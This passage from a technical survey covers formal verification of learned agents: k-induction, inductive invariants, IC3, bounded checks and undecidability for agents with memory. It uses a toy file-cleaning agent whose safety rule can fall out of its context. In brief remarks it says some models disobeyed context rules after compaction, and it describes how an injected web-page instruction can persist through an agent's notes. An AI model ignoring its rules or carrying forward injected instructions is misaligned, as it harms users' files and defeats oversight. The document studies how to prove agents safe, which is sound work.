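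Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) had a related problem with liveness in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*. Their tool, whiRL, refuted "eventually" properties by searching for a lasso, a run that ends in a repeating loop. A running counter in the state hides the loop, as time-stamped records do, so they looked instead for a long stretch without the desired event, which shows a delay but not a violation.

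### Aurora, a controller with ten observations of memory

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) introduced whiRL 2.0, the main early demonstration of k-induction on learned agents. The tool it builds on, whiRL, could find violations but could prove a property only under very strong assumptions, such as that every run ends within a few steps. The new version alternates between a bounded check and a k-induction query, and raises k by one whenever neither determines whether the property holds.

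The main example was Aurora, a neural network that sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet. If the computer sends too fast, the connection becomes congested and loses data. After each decision, Aurora receives an observation made up of three numbers: whether delays are rising or falling, how the current delay compares with the lowest so far, and how the rate of sending compares with the rate of arrival. Its input is a window of the last ten observations, 30 numbers in all. These pass through one hidden layer of 48 neurons to a single output, which is positive to speed up, negative to slow down and zero to keep the current rate.

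The window is Aurora's memory, and it suits k-induction because each step adds one observation and drops the oldest, so after ten steps nothing remains of the starting window. Amir and colleagues also wanted Aurora to behave well from any starting point, so they counted every state as initial. A path from any state is therefore a legitimate run of the model, which avoids the problem in version B, where the solver started from an impossible memory.

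Overlapping windows also make the search smaller. Two consecutive windows have nine observations in common, and whiRL 2.0 requires them to agree on those nine. This reduces the inputs for five consecutive states from 150 numbers to 42, because the states contain only 14 different observations. The solver still has to reason about five copies of the network. A language model's context has vastly more entries than Aurora's window, and a later section covers how that affects proofs.

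### Proving that something eventually happens

Amir and colleagues set out to prove two liveness properties. If network conditions stay excellent, Aurora should eventually speed up, and if conditions stay poor, it should eventually slow down. Write goal(s) for "the desired event happens in s". The query is then:

T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬goal(s₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬goal(sₖ)

The safety query searches for k good states followed by a bad one, while the liveness query searches for k consecutive states without the desired event. If no such sequence exists anywhere, no run can avoid the event forever, and the liveness proof needs no base case. If one does exist, the result is inconclusive, since the event may still happen at the next step.

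A successful proof shows that the event happens at least once in every k consecutive states, which is stronger than showing that it eventually happens. The method therefore can't prove a liveness property when the wait has no fixed limit, even if the wait always ends. A growing log doesn't by itself prevent a proof, because the query doesn't depend on states repeating.

The distinct-states condition can't be used in this query. Removing a loop from a run to a bad state still leaves a run to that state, but a liveness violation can be the loop itself. For example, a controller might stay in one state forever and never speed up. Requiring two different states would exclude this failure, so the query would return a false proof.

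Amir and colleagues report that, on a six-core desktop computer, they proved the first property with k = 2 within a few seconds and the second with k = 5 in about 4.5 hours. The two queries also allowed different inputs, so the difference in time does not measure the effect of the three extra copies alone.

### What the proofs assumed, and an error in one of them

Both results concern a network whose conditions never change category. Conditions are "excellent" if, in all ten observations, delays are almost steady and almost at their minimum, and data arrives exactly as fast as Aurora sends it. They are "poor" if delays are just as low but Aurora sends data at least twice as fast as it arrives. This can happen when the equipment along the route has little room to queue data and discards the excess. Within these ranges, the next observation can take any value, regardless of what Aurora has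 just done.

Leaving the environment this free is a safe over-approximation as long as the conditions persist. On a real connection, the conditions depend on the controller. If Aurora keeps sending faster, it eventually fills the connection, and conditions stop being excellent. The proofs don't cover that change, or a network that alternates between good and bad conditions.

The larger problem is that the second property, that Aurora always slows down eventually under poor conditions, turned out to be false. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024) found this when they rechecked the Aurora properties with their own tool, Reinfier, in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*. They traced the disagreement to an incorrect encoding of the property in whiRL and report that whiRL's developers confirmed the mistake. In their tests, the property held only when Aurora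 was sending about 50 times as fast as data arrived, compared with the factor of 2 in the original claim.

The stricter property, that Aurora slows down at the next step, also began to hold at a factor of about 50. One likely reason is that a window of ten identical observations stays the same when an eleventh identical observation arrives. If Aurora fails to slow down once on such a window, it can keep failing forever, which violates both the "immediately" and the "eventually" properties.

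The first result is also in doubt. Reinfier returned "falsified" for the property that the agent eventually speeds up under excellent conditions, and Yang and colleagues list the same verdict for whiRL, although the 2021 paper reports a proof. Reinfier's result would be compatible with that proof if its counterexample were a single decision not to speed up, because the k = 2 proof allows one such decision as long as the next one is different, but the two would conflict if the counterexample were a window that can repeat.

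The logic of k-induction is sound, and none of this counts against it. But a solver only checks the formula it is given, so 4.5 hours of computation can't show that the formula describes the wrong property. The two Aurora results are better evidence that the method can handle a small learned agent than that Aurora behaves as claimed.

Amir and colleagues also proved a safety property of Pensieve, a network that chooses the resolution of streamed video based on its last eight downloads. They showed that on slow connections, where each four-second piece of video takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download, Pensieve always prefers some lower resolution to the highest one. The proof took about 20 minutes with k = 1. Every download ends, so this agent has no infinite runs.

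### Later tools

Reinfier's main additions address the kind of mistake its developers found. An engineer writes a property in a concise, Python-like language instead of coding it directly against a solver, and can check it with several network verifiers. The tool can also vary a number in the property and search for where the verdict changes, which is how Yang and colleagues found the factor of 50. A verdict of "falsified" alone would not have shown how far Aurora was from the intended behaviour.

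One weakness of Reinfier is that its printed formula for liveness requires all states on the path to differ. Taken literally, the formula limits a "proven" verdict to runs that never repeat a state. Yang and colleagues say that the tool also can't handle randomness or an unknown environment directly, and that verification takes a long time.

They also combined it with training. Their system trains a network, checks the required properties, uses the size of any violation to adjust the rewards, and repeats until every property is proved. On six standard control tasks, all the final networks satisfied their properties, while networks from ordinary training failed on three. Several of these properties concern a single decision, so they are easier to prove than a claim about long runs.

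k-induction is well established for conventional software. Dantas and colleagues compare ten current program verifiers, of which three support it: ESBMC, CPAchecker and 2LS. Researchers have also begun to use language models to suggest the extra facts that a failing step case needs. ESBMC can check those suggestions, so a wrong one doesn't lead to a wrong proof.

Verification of neural agents still rarely uses k-induction. A July 2026 comparison of verification tools by Marzari and colleagues lists no tool based on it, and the only formal method there that covers many steps uses certificates from control theory. *Verifying Omega-Regular Properties of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Proof Certificates*, from 2025, applies certificates to a broad class of properties that includes safety and liveness. A certificate is typically a function on states that must satisfy certain conditions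 at each transition. The verifier can check it without making k copies of the network, but someone first has to find the function.

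## Inductive invariants and how they are found

Once version B of the file-cleaning agent keeps a log that grows at every step, no value of k lets k-induction prove it safe. One extra fact, that the rule is always in the context, makes k = 1 enough. An inductive invariant is a fact of this kind, strong enough to carry itself from each step to the next. Formally it is a set of states, written Inv here, that meets three conditions. With ⇒ for "implies" and the other symbols as before, the conditions that Fan, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-IC3*, give amount to this:

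- I(s) ⇒ Inv(s). The set contains every initial state.
- Inv(s) ∧ T(s, s′) ⇒ Inv(s′). No transition leaves the set.
- Inv(s) ⇒ ¬bad(s). The set contains no bad state.

Every run starts inside the set and never leaves it, so no run reaches a bad state, however long it lasts. Proving this requires only the three checks, none of which involves more than one transition.

### Version B in one step

For version B, the invariant is "the rule is in the context and no file is missing". Both halves are true initially. The software pins the rule, so it is still in the context after any step. An agent with the rule in its context refuses every deletion, so no file goes missing. A bad state is one with a missing file, so no state that satisfies the invariant is bad. The argument doesn't depend on the number of entries, the wording of the records or the length of the log, so it holds for a context of 200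 entries and for one of 200 million.

Neither half is enough alone. "No file is missing" fails the second condition at the same state that made k-induction fail, where the rule is not in the context and a deletion is pending. Such a state is called a counterexample to induction. "The rule is in the context" meets the second condition but doesn't exclude bad states, since a file could already be missing.

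For version A, the same candidate fails the second condition in only one situation. The solver returns a state in which every file is in place and the 200 entries include the rule, but the next step pushes the rule out. In a real run, this is the transition from s₁₉₉ to s₂₀₀, one step before a deletion can happen. The transition leaves the proposed set but does not violate the property, because no file is missing yet. An engineer still has to work out whether the agent can reach the state the solver returned. Here it can, and a different invariant would not help because the property is false.

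When a property is true, an invariant exists, because the set of all states the agent can reach meets the three conditions. It is hard to describe that set, or a larger one that still excludes the bad states, in a form that a solver can check. No algorithm can do this for every system (see the next section), but several methods work on many of them.

### Growing a set and shrinking one

The most direct method computes the reachable states. It starts with the initial states, adds every state reachable from them in one step, and repeats with the enlarged set until a round adds nothing new. The result is the smallest invariant. For version B, the set stops growing after 199 rounds, when the context is full. If the state includes the growing log, every round adds new states, so the search never ends.

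The same contrast appears in the two small recurrent networks from the section on unrolling. In the two-input network of Hosseini and colleagues, the output starts at 0 and stays there. An exact growing search therefore stops after one round with the invariant z = 0, which proves that z never exceeds 2 at any step, although bound propagation could not prove this even at step 3. In the one-neuron network of Jacoby and colleagues, the memory can be anywhere from 0 to 3 after one step and from 0 to 6 after two, and this range keeps growing, so the same search never stops.

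Hosseini and colleagues also search from the other direction, starting with every conceivable state, including those with impossible memories. They then compute where the system could be after one step, after two, and so on. Because the first set contains every state, the sets can never grow. If one contains no bad state, all later steps are safe, and only the earlier ones need a separate check. This method suits an agent that forgets where it started, such as Aurora with its window of ten observations. The method cannot prove version B safe, because a context that starts without the rule never regains it, and a missing file stays missing.

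A different way of shrinking does work for version B. It starts with the good states only and repeatedly discards any state that can step outside the set:

- The first round discards the states where the rule is missing and a deletion is waiting.
- The second discards those where the rule is missing and a read is waiting, since the next request may be a deletion.
- Nothing else can step outside, so what remains is "the rule is in the context and no file is missing", the invariant from before.

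For version A, the second round also discards full contexts that contain the rule. The third round discards contexts of 199 entries, the fourth discards those of 198, and round 201 discards the initial state. This shows that the property is false and that the shortest violation takes 201 steps.

### Searching backwards from a failure

Computing such sets exactly often takes too much computation for a large circuit. Aaron Bradley's *SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling* (2011) introduced IC3, or property-directed reachability, which also works backwards from failures but derives only the facts needed to block them. Fan and colleagues describe it as a state-of-the-art algorithm for checking safety properties of hardware.

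IC3 maintains a sequence of approximations F₀, F₁, F₂, …, called frames. F₀ is the set of initial states, and each later Fᵢ contains at least every state the system can reach within i steps. The tool searches for a bad state just beyond the last frame, then for a state in the previous frame that leads to it, and continues backwards. A chain that reaches an initial state is a real counterexample. If some state in the chain has no predecessor in the frame before, the tool adds a fact, called a lemma, that excludes the state. When two neighbouring frames become identical, no transition leads out of them, and their common contents are an inductive invariant.

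On version B, the search might begin with a state in which the context has 37 entries, the rule is missing and a deletion is waiting. No initial state leads there. Excluding only that state would achieve little, so the tool tries to generalise by dropping details as long as the remaining description is still unreachable in one step. It can drop the 37 entries and the waiting deletion, which leaves "the rule is missing". The lemma is therefore "the rule is present", which is the fact that k-induction lacked and which the tool has found by itself. Version B preserves this lemma from every state that satisfies it, so the frames soon coincide.

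In version A, the same lemma holds for the first step but not after a step from a full context. The tool therefore has to exclude full contexts, then contexts of 199 entries, and so on, until the chain of predecessors reaches an initial state 201 steps back.

Each query uses one copy of the transition relation, which is why Bradley could describe the method as working without unrolling. The work instead grows with the number of queries and lemmas, which depends on how well the tool generalises. *CIll* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 Hardware Model Checking Competition had 46 cases that no entrant solved.

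### Templates, and a bound that grows with time

IC3 was designed for true/false variables. For a recurrent network, whose memory consists of real numbers, Jacoby and colleagues fix the form of the invariant in advance and search only for its constants. Their template bounds each memory value by a multiple of the time elapsed. In the one-neuron network, m starts at 0 and becomes max(0, m + x) at each step, with inputs x between −3 and 3. If m is the memory at the start of step t, the template for its upper bound is

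m ≤ α(t − 1).

The aim is to find an α that proves the output stays below 16 for five steps. A candidate can fail in two ways, and each one indicates which direction to try next:

| α | Does every step preserve the bound? | Highest output the bound allows at step 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No, because an input of 3 at step 1 makes m equal 3 | – | too tight, so raise α |
| 3 | Yes | 15 | proved |
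| 4 | Yes | 19 | too loose, so lower α |

Any α from 3 up to, but not including, 3.25 works, and a binary search soon finds one.

With α = 3, the bound is m ≤ 3(t − 1). It is true at t = 1, when m is 0. If it is true at step t, the largest input raises the memory to at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, which is what the bound allows at step t + 1. The bound therefore holds at every step. The output at step t is at most 3t, so it stays below 16 through step 5. The proof correctly fails at step 6, where the output can reach 18.

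The bound satisfies the first two conditions at every t, but it excludes the bad states only while t is at most 5. An invariant that depends on time can therefore hold forever and still give only bounded assurance about the property. Unbounded assurance requires a set that excludes the bad states at every t, which is easiest to ensure if the set doesn't depend on t. Suppose the network halved its memory before adding each input, so that m became max(0, m/2 + x). Then m ≤ 6 would be an invariant, since half of 6 plus the largest input, 3, is 6, and the output would stay below 16 forever. In the original network, memory decreases only when an input is negative, so repeated positive inputs can push it past any fixed limit.

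### What RnnVerify proved

Jacoby and colleagues built this method into a tool called RnnVerify. It replaces each memory unit with an ordinary input, which may take any value that the invariant allows, and adds one more input for the time t. The resulting network has no memory and is only one neuron larger than the original, whatever the horizon. A verifier for feed-forward networks then checks whether one step preserves the bounds and whether the bounds rule out the bad output. This is why RnnVerify took only 2.5 seconds on the 180-step check that the unrolling tool could not complete.

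Finding the constants is harder when several memory units feed into one another. Suppose the next value of m₁ can be as large as m₁ + m₂ + 3. The bound m₁ ≤ 8(t − 1) holds at each step as long as m₂ stays at 0. If m₂ can grow to 3(t − 1), the sum can reach 11t − 8, which exceeds the permitted 8t from step 3 onwards. Because loosening one bound can break another, RnnVerify uses a mixed-integer solver to choose all the constants of a layer together. The solver needs constraints for every step up to the horizon, but only for one layer at a time, and it was never the bottleneck in the experiments.

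The main test used six networks of about 220 neurons each, trained to recognise which of 20 people is speaking. Each query fixed a voice sample, allowed every input value to vary by up to 0.01 at each step, and checked whether the second most likely speaker could overtake the first at the final step. With 25 samples and horizons from 2 to 20 steps, there were 475 queries per network and 2,850 in all. RnnVerify proved 1,919 of them (67%) and returned no verdict on the other 931. The median query took about 5.4 seconds, and the slowest took 95 minutes.

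The overall rate hides a large difference between the networks:

| Memory units in the recurrent layers | Queries proved, out of 475 | Proved at 20 steps, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 475 | 25 |
| 2 and 2 | 475 | 25 |
| 4 | 336 | 12 |
| 4 and 2 | 329 | 15 |
| 4 and 4 | 240 | 8 |
| 8 | 64 | 2 |

The network with one layer of eight units passed all 25 queries at two steps, but only five at three steps and two at four or more. Jacoby and colleagues explain that the linear bounds keep loosening as t grows, while the real memory values usually don't grow much. An inconclusive result could also mean that the network can confuse two speakers, and the tool's output doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

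RnnVerify avoids the extra computation of a long horizon, but each query still covers a finite number of steps. Its invariants bound how fast the memory can grow, so for an agent that keeps running, the bounds eventually become too loose to be useful.

### A pole balanced for ever

Hosseini and Lomuscio published the first sound method for unbounded checks on recurrent agents in a closed loop, but reported no experiments. Their method collects every action the agent could take while the environment stays safe, and checks that none of these actions leads from any safe state to an unsafe one. The check ignores when the agent takes each action. For example, an agent that balances a pole pushes left at some moments and right at others. A push in the wrong direction near the limit would tip the pole over, so the check can fail even if the agent never pushes the wrong way there.

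In 2025, Hosseini and colleagues kept the agent's memory and the environment in one set and used the growing and shrinking searches described above. They tested the searches on Cart Pole, a simulation in which an agent pushes a cart to keep the pole on it upright. The agent sees only the cart's position and the pole's angle, so a recurrent network can use its memory to tell how fast they are changing. The property was that if the cart starts at the centre with the pole upright, the pole's angle never exceeds a given limit and the cart never moves more than one unit from the centre. They limited the search to depth 9 and 10,000 seconds.

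For a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units each, the tool proved the property at all four limits (4.5, 6, 9 and 18 degrees) in 5 to 12 seconds each. These are unbounded guarantees for a learned agent with memory, but they apply to a piecewise-linear approximation of the simulator, as in Lunar Lander. For a network with a single layer of 16 units, the tool refuted the property at every limit, taking less than three seconds each time.

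The third network, with one layer of 32 units, gave puzzling results. The tool ran out of time at depth 9 for the limits of 6 and 18 degrees and took 7,571 seconds to finish at 9 degrees, but the results table lists the narrowest limit, 4.5 degrees, as proved in 41 seconds by a growing search that stopped after three steps. If that is right, the other three limits hold too, because a pole that stays within 4.5 degrees also stays within any wider limit, and the growing search computes the same sets whatever the limit. The paper says only that this network was more challenging to verify. Until someone explains the discrepancy, it is better to rely on the results for the 16-unit networks.

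Network size alone doesn't predict the difficulty here, since the two-layer network has as many recurrent units as the one that timed out. A search that grows each round finishes quickly if the agent soon returns to situations it has already been in. If the agent keeps the pole upright but drifts through slightly different positions and memories, every round adds new situations to the search.

### Language models that propose invariants

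Someone who understands a design can often see the right invariant at once. Su and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds three numbers in two orders and should get the same total. Halfway through, one part of the circuit holds r₁ and r₂, the other holds r₃ and r₄, and the invariant is r₁ + r₂ = r₃ + r₄. Standard IC3 describes states bit by bit, and the number of lemmas it needs to express this equation grows exponentially with the number of bits.

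Language models can also read the design and suggest invariants. A wrong suggestion doesn't endanger the proof, because a solver accepts only invariants that meet the three conditions. In *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025) measured the models' success rates at up to 78% for writing loop invariants, but no more than 16% for repairing incorrect ones. In *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025), the k-induction tool ESBMC solved 68 of 133 single-loop C programs, while a system that combined GPT-4 with a model checker solved 107.

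A correct invariant can still be useless. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that must never set x to 700. The invariant "x is positive" is true but doesn't rule out 700, whereas "x is 3 more than a multiple of 7" does, because 700 is a multiple of 7. The paper tested nine models on 866 programs from a verification competition. For 710 of them, the best model, GPT-5.2, wrote an invariant that the solver confirmed. With a 60-second limit, its invariants let the solver prove or refute 21 programs that it couldn't decide alone, but with a 500-second limit they added only one. In 19 of the 50 timeouts examined, the model had only repeated the statement to be proved. The same system solved 24 programs from a separate set that the ordinary solver had failed to solve in ten minutes, so the small gain on the 866 partly reflects how many of them were already easy.

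The results improved when researchers gave the model one failure at a time. In *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026) first asked Claude Opus 4.6 for complete invariants. For two-phase commit, a protocol by which several computers agree whether to carry out or abandon a transaction, the model made 44 attempts before time ran out. Each attempt contained 13 to 26 clauses, many of them correct, but at least one was always too strong, and the solver's counterexample didn't identify which.

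Cao and colleagues then put the same model inside an IC3 search, where it only had to explain why a particular bad state was unreachable. This took two calls to the model and 171 seconds. The combined system found invariants for all 29 protocols, compared with 23 for the model alone. A weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 27 inside the same search, which suggests that dividing the problem this way contributed more than the strength of the model. The search used small instances with a fixed number of computers. A separate proof system then confirmed each invariant for any number of computers, and AI agents wrote most of those proofs.

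Results on hardware are similar, but the limits are clearer. Fan and colleagues let GPT-5.6-Sol guide an IC3 search on 14 problems, most of them chosen because they were hard for conventional tools. The guided search solved ten within an hour, while the two best competing tools solved five each. Su and colleagues started with 222 checks on three small processors and kept the 76 that three conventional engines could not prove in five hours. With invariants from GPT-5.2, their system proved 43 of the 76, one of them after the time limit had passed. The 33 it failed to prove were all for SERV, a processor that handles numbers one bit at a time.

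The SERV failures occur because the bounded check is too short. Su and colleagues use this check to reject false invariants before they try to prove anything. On SERV, a single addition takes roughly one cycle per bit, and the shortest run that exposes a false invariant can be close to 100 cycles long. The check rarely gets that far, so false invariants survive and waste the rest of the search. Long-running agents can cause the same problem. On version A, the invariant "the rule is always in the context" would pass this kind of check at any depth below 200.

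None of these experiments looked for invariants of a neural network. The circuits and protocols have named parts, and a language model can recover from the source why their designers expected them to work. A trained network's weights come with no such explanation, so the success rates may not carry over to neural networks.

### Proving, stating and modelling

If AI agents can write most of the proofs for Cao and colleagues' 29 protocols with little human help, writing proofs may no longer be what prevents engineers from verifying agents.

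For some agents it probably isn't. But each of those protocols came with a precise statement of the property and a complete description of the system. A deployed agent usually lacks both, and an engineer has to supply them before the search for a proof can begin.

Stating the property is difficult even for ordinary code. Formal specifications are rarely available for large software systems, so the tool in *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to infer them. In one example, a function reads four bytes from memory without checking that they exist. The model first proposes that the function needs a valid address. A solver shows that this isn't enough, and the model revises the requirement to four readable bytes. A specification inferred from code may treat a mistake in the code as intended behaviour, so the tool also looks at how the rest of the program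 calls the function. Even then, Sun and colleagues claim results only within explicit bounds.

Better provers don't remove this risk. A faster one would only have returned the misleading answer about Aurora sooner.

Modelling is harder still for an agent built on a language model. The second condition refers to T, the complete list of which states can follow which. T is four short rules for version B, but for a real assistant it includes the computation of a network with billions of weights and whatever users and websites may send. Part of this is ordinary software, where engineers can state an invariant and make a gate enforce it, as a later section describes. The rest includes the premise that the model obeys any rule in its context. To prove that, an engineer would first need to define "obeys" for every command the model might write, including a script that deletes files as a side effect.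 The premise may also be false, as it was for some models in the compaction experiments, in which case it cannot be proved.

Proving also remains laborious, even when the property is precise and the model is complete. Under those conditions, the tools still ran out of time on all of the SERV checks and on part of the verification of the 32-unit Cart Pole network. A network might also satisfy a property only because its particular weights happen to work in every case. Its shortest proof could then be a case analysis that grows with the network, which even a more capable prover could not shorten.

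## How the kind of memory limits what can be proved

Faster tools may eventually finish the Cart Pole searches that ran out of time, but no tool can determine for every agent with memory whether a property holds over unlimited runs. Hosseini and colleagues proved that this problem is undecidable for agents and environments built from piecewise-linear parts, like those in the previous sections. They also proved that the problem is decidable over a fixed number of steps, which means that some procedure always stops with the right answer.

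A claim about an agent's first t steps can be decided by unrolling those steps, which turns the claim into a finite formula. A mixed-integer solver always finishes on such a formula, though it may take a very long time.

### A network that can imitate any computer

The undecidability proof uses a very simple environment. The agent sees the whole state, and its action becomes the next state, so o(x) = x and τ(x, a) = {a}. The property to verify is that the first component of the action eventually exceeds some number c. Verifying this system means predicting what a recurrent network will output over an unlimited run.

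Proving properties of a stateful agent over an unlimited horizon is impossible in general, because a recurrent network that stores exact numbers can imitate any computer. *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1991) shows how to build one that imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with a fixed program and an unlimited tape. Three counters with no upper limit can replace the tape, and the network can store each counter as a single number between 0 and 1. It stores the count s as q = 1 − 1/2^s, so the counts 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 0, 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8.

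- To add one, it replaces q with q/2 + 1/2.
- To subtract one, it replaces q with 2q − 1.
- To test for zero, it computes 2q and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. This gives 0 if the count is 0, and 1 otherwise.

Their neurons compute this kind of function, a linear expression followed by clipping. The rest of the network holds the machine's program and selects which operation to apply. The 1991 design needed fewer than 100,000 neurons to imitate a universal machine, which can run any program. *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) reduced this to about 1,000.

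Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. A network can run a program and set one neuron to 1 when the program stops, so no procedure can tell, for every network, whether a given neuron ever reaches 1. Siegelmann and Sontag point out that the question becomes decidable if neurons can output only 0 or 1, because N such neurons have at most 2^N joint states.

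*Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) extends the result to networks that use max(0, ·). Two such units can replace one clipping neuron, because max(0, v) − max(0, v − 1) equals v clipped to the range from 0 to 1. In the paper's construction, the difference between two particular neurons is 1 at the step when the program stops and 0 at every other step. If the agent's action is this difference and c is 1/2, a verifier that worked for every agent would solve Turing's problem.

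Hosseini and colleagues cite a different theorem from the same paper, about whether the network gives any string of symbols a probability above c. That theorem doesn't apply to their system, because the probability is a product of terms containing exponentials, which a piecewise-linear agent can't output exactly. Their conclusion still holds, because the two-neuron construction does apply. The construction also covers safety, since the system has only one possible run and "the action never exceeds c" is therefore true exactly when "the action eventually exceeds c" is false.

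### What undecidability leaves open

Bounded checks at depth 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually find any violation of a safety property in a piecewise-linear system. But no method can confirm safety for every safe agent, and this limit applies to both of the proof methods described in earlier sections.

No general formula can compute, from an agent's description, a sufficient depth for a bounded check. If one could, checking to that depth would settle every case, which contradicts the theorem. Chen and colleagues similarly proved that, for networks that assign probabilities to strings, the length of the most probable string can outgrow every computable function of the network's size.

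Some safe agents also have no inductive invariant that a solver could check. If every safe agent had one made of finitely many linear inequalities, a tool could test all such candidates one by one, alternating with ever deeper bounded checks. It would always find either an invariant or a violation, so the problem would be decidable, which it is not. The set of all reachable states is still an invariant for these agents, but no finite list of linear inequalities describes it or any other invariant that proves safety.

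Neither limit prevents proofs about particular agents. In the same paper as the undecidability theorem, Hosseini and colleagues used their tool to prove that a network with two layers of 16 units keeps the pole balanced forever. Engineers can also choose designs that are easy to verify.

Undecidability doesn't prevent fixed permissions from blocking an unsafe action, or prevent anyone from measuring how often one particular agent fails over 1,000 steps. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of security for language-model agents, describe an agent instructed to simulate a given program and delete the root directory if and only if the program stops. No verifier can correctly decide, for every agent of this kind, whether it is safe. They conclude that undecidability "renders risk pre-quantification impossible" and that fixed permissions can't govern such agents. But if the surrounding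 software refuses every command to delete the root directory, the agent can't delete it, and nobody has to predict whether the program stops.

### Memory with few states

How far these limits apply in practice depends on where the agent keeps its memory:

| Kind of memory | What a proof for all steps has to cover | Can one procedure settle every agent of this kind? |
|---|---|---|
| Small and finite | Every pair of environment state and memory | Yes, if the environment is also finite |
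| Sliding window | Every possible content of the window | Yes, if the environment is also finite, but usually not in practice |
| Growing store | Contents of any length | No |
| Weights that change during use | Every network that the updates can produce | No, if the weights are exact numbers |

When memory is finite and small, a verifier can examine the product of environment and memory, which is the set of all pairs (x, h). The model of the file-cleaning agent has 200 possible entry counts and three true-or-false facts, which gives 200 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 1,600 combinations. A program can list them all, follow every transition and settle any safety or liveness property of the model. Ten yes/no flags of memory multiply the number of environment states by 1,024, so an environment with a million states gives about a billion pairs, which is still manageable. Each further flag doubles the total.

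The environment has to be finite as well, because it can hold information for the agent. In the copying environment from the undecidability proof, a network without memory could output all its neuron values as its action and receive them back as its next observation. The loop would then behave exactly like a recurrent network, so verification is undecidable even for some agents with no memory. An assistant that saves a file and opens it later also uses its environment as memory.

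### Windows that forget and windows that don't

A sliding window of W entries retains nothing from more than W steps ago if each step adds one entry and that entry doesn't depend on what the window already contains. The ten-observation window of Aurora, the internet-transfer controller, meets both conditions in the model used for proofs about it.

Language models usually break the second condition because they also read their own output. Suppose version A of the file-cleaning agent, which drops the oldest entry when its context is full, copies the rule into each new entry whenever it can see the rule. The original entry still disappears after step 200, but by then newer entries contain the rule, so the agent refuses deletions forever. The invariant is "the newest entry contains the rule and no file is missing". Copying the rule at least once every 200 steps would also work.

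The same mechanism can preserve a malicious instruction. If the agent quotes one from a web page in its notes and later quotes those notes, the instruction can outlast the W-step window by any number of steps. A proof that old input stops affecting the agent after W steps therefore has to show that the agent never passes it on, either in its output or through files that it will read again.

An agent can use its window as general-purpose memory if it copies information forward before that information drops out. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) proves this for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer of fixed size with a window of s tokens can solve the same problems as a Turing machine with s cells of tape, up to a constant factor, provided the window is at least as long as the input. The proof uses the window as a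 queue. At each step, the transformer reads the oldest token and writes a new one that records both a tape symbol and the current state of the program, so the contents of the tape keep circulating. One step of the Turing machine can take a full turn of the queue, or about s tokens. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) reduces this to about s^c tokens per step, where c can be as close to 0 as desired if the network has enough layers and attention heads.

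Both papers use specially constructed weights, so neither shows that a trained model behaves this way. The results do show that the transformer architecture alone doesn't make verification easy. A verifier that handled every transformer with a window of s tokens would also have to predict the behavior of every program that runs in roughly s cells of memory. Many such problems are complete for polynomial space, and researchers widely believe that these take exponential time in the worst case.

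Compaction, which replaces old text with a summary, keeps the memory finite. *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) analyses a fixed model with a fixed window and different ways of managing text that doesn't fit. With summaries, the system can do only what a computer with a constant amount of memory can do, however long the input. Compaction is therefore harmless to a verifier in principle, although Yue's inbox shows that a summary can lose an essential fact.

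### Stores that grow

Another method in Cui and colleagues' comparison keeps the whole text outside the window. The model reads a stretch at the front, the software adds the output to the end, and the window moves forward by one token. This gives the system as much memory as the input is long. The text keeps its length because the model writes one symbol for each one it passes, so the system has finitely many states. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) showed in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that if the model may sometimes write two symbols, the text can grow without limit and the system can imitate any Turing machine. They wrote a prompt with which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 rules of such a system.

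An earlier construction is closer to an agent with a notebook. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, another Google model, to a dictionary of named values. In each cycle, simple software takes the next prompt from the dictionary, fills in stored values, sends the prompt to the model and saves any assignments in the reply. The system simulates a small universal Turing machine with 15 states, using one prompt template for each state and one dictionary entry for each tape cell.

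These demonstrations make the strong assumptions that the store has no size limit and that the model always picks its most probable output, so it answers the same prompt the same way every time. The prompts were also hard to write. Schuurmans reports that some models failed and that Flan-U-PaLM did not reliably follow instructions of the form "if this, do that, otherwise do something else".

Universality also provides little information about the model itself. Cui and colleagues note that if the software around a model can run Python programs, the whole system is universal whatever the model does, because Python is. Most coding agents can run Python. No procedure can therefore verify every system of this type, but this does not settle whether the behaviour of a particular coding agent can be verified.

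### Memory in the weights

An agent can also store what it learns in its own weights, which Ding and colleagues include among the places where long-running agents keep their state. In the closed-loop model, the function r that produces the action and the next memory was fixed. If the agent trains while it runs, r and the transition relation both change, so a proof about the original weights no longer applies after the first update.

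An engineer can restore a fixed transition relation by treating the weights as part of h and the training rule as part of r. An invariant must then hold for every set of weights that the updates can produce. Consider the network from the previous section that halves its memory before adding an input of at most 3, for which m ≤ 6 is an invariant. Replace the factor 1/2 with a weight w that the agent can adjust:

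m′ = max(0, w·m + x)

If the updates keep w between 0 and 3/4, the invariant becomes m ≤ 12, since (3/4 × 12) + 3 = 12. If w can reach 1 and stay there, m has no upper limit.

The expression w·m was linear when w was a constant, but it is now the product of two unknowns, so the system is no longer piecewise-linear. As a result, neither the mixed-integer encoding nor Hosseini and colleagues' theorem about bounded verification applies directly. A simpler option is to freeze the weights between updates and verify each new version before using it, though the proof must then also cover any memory the new version inherits.

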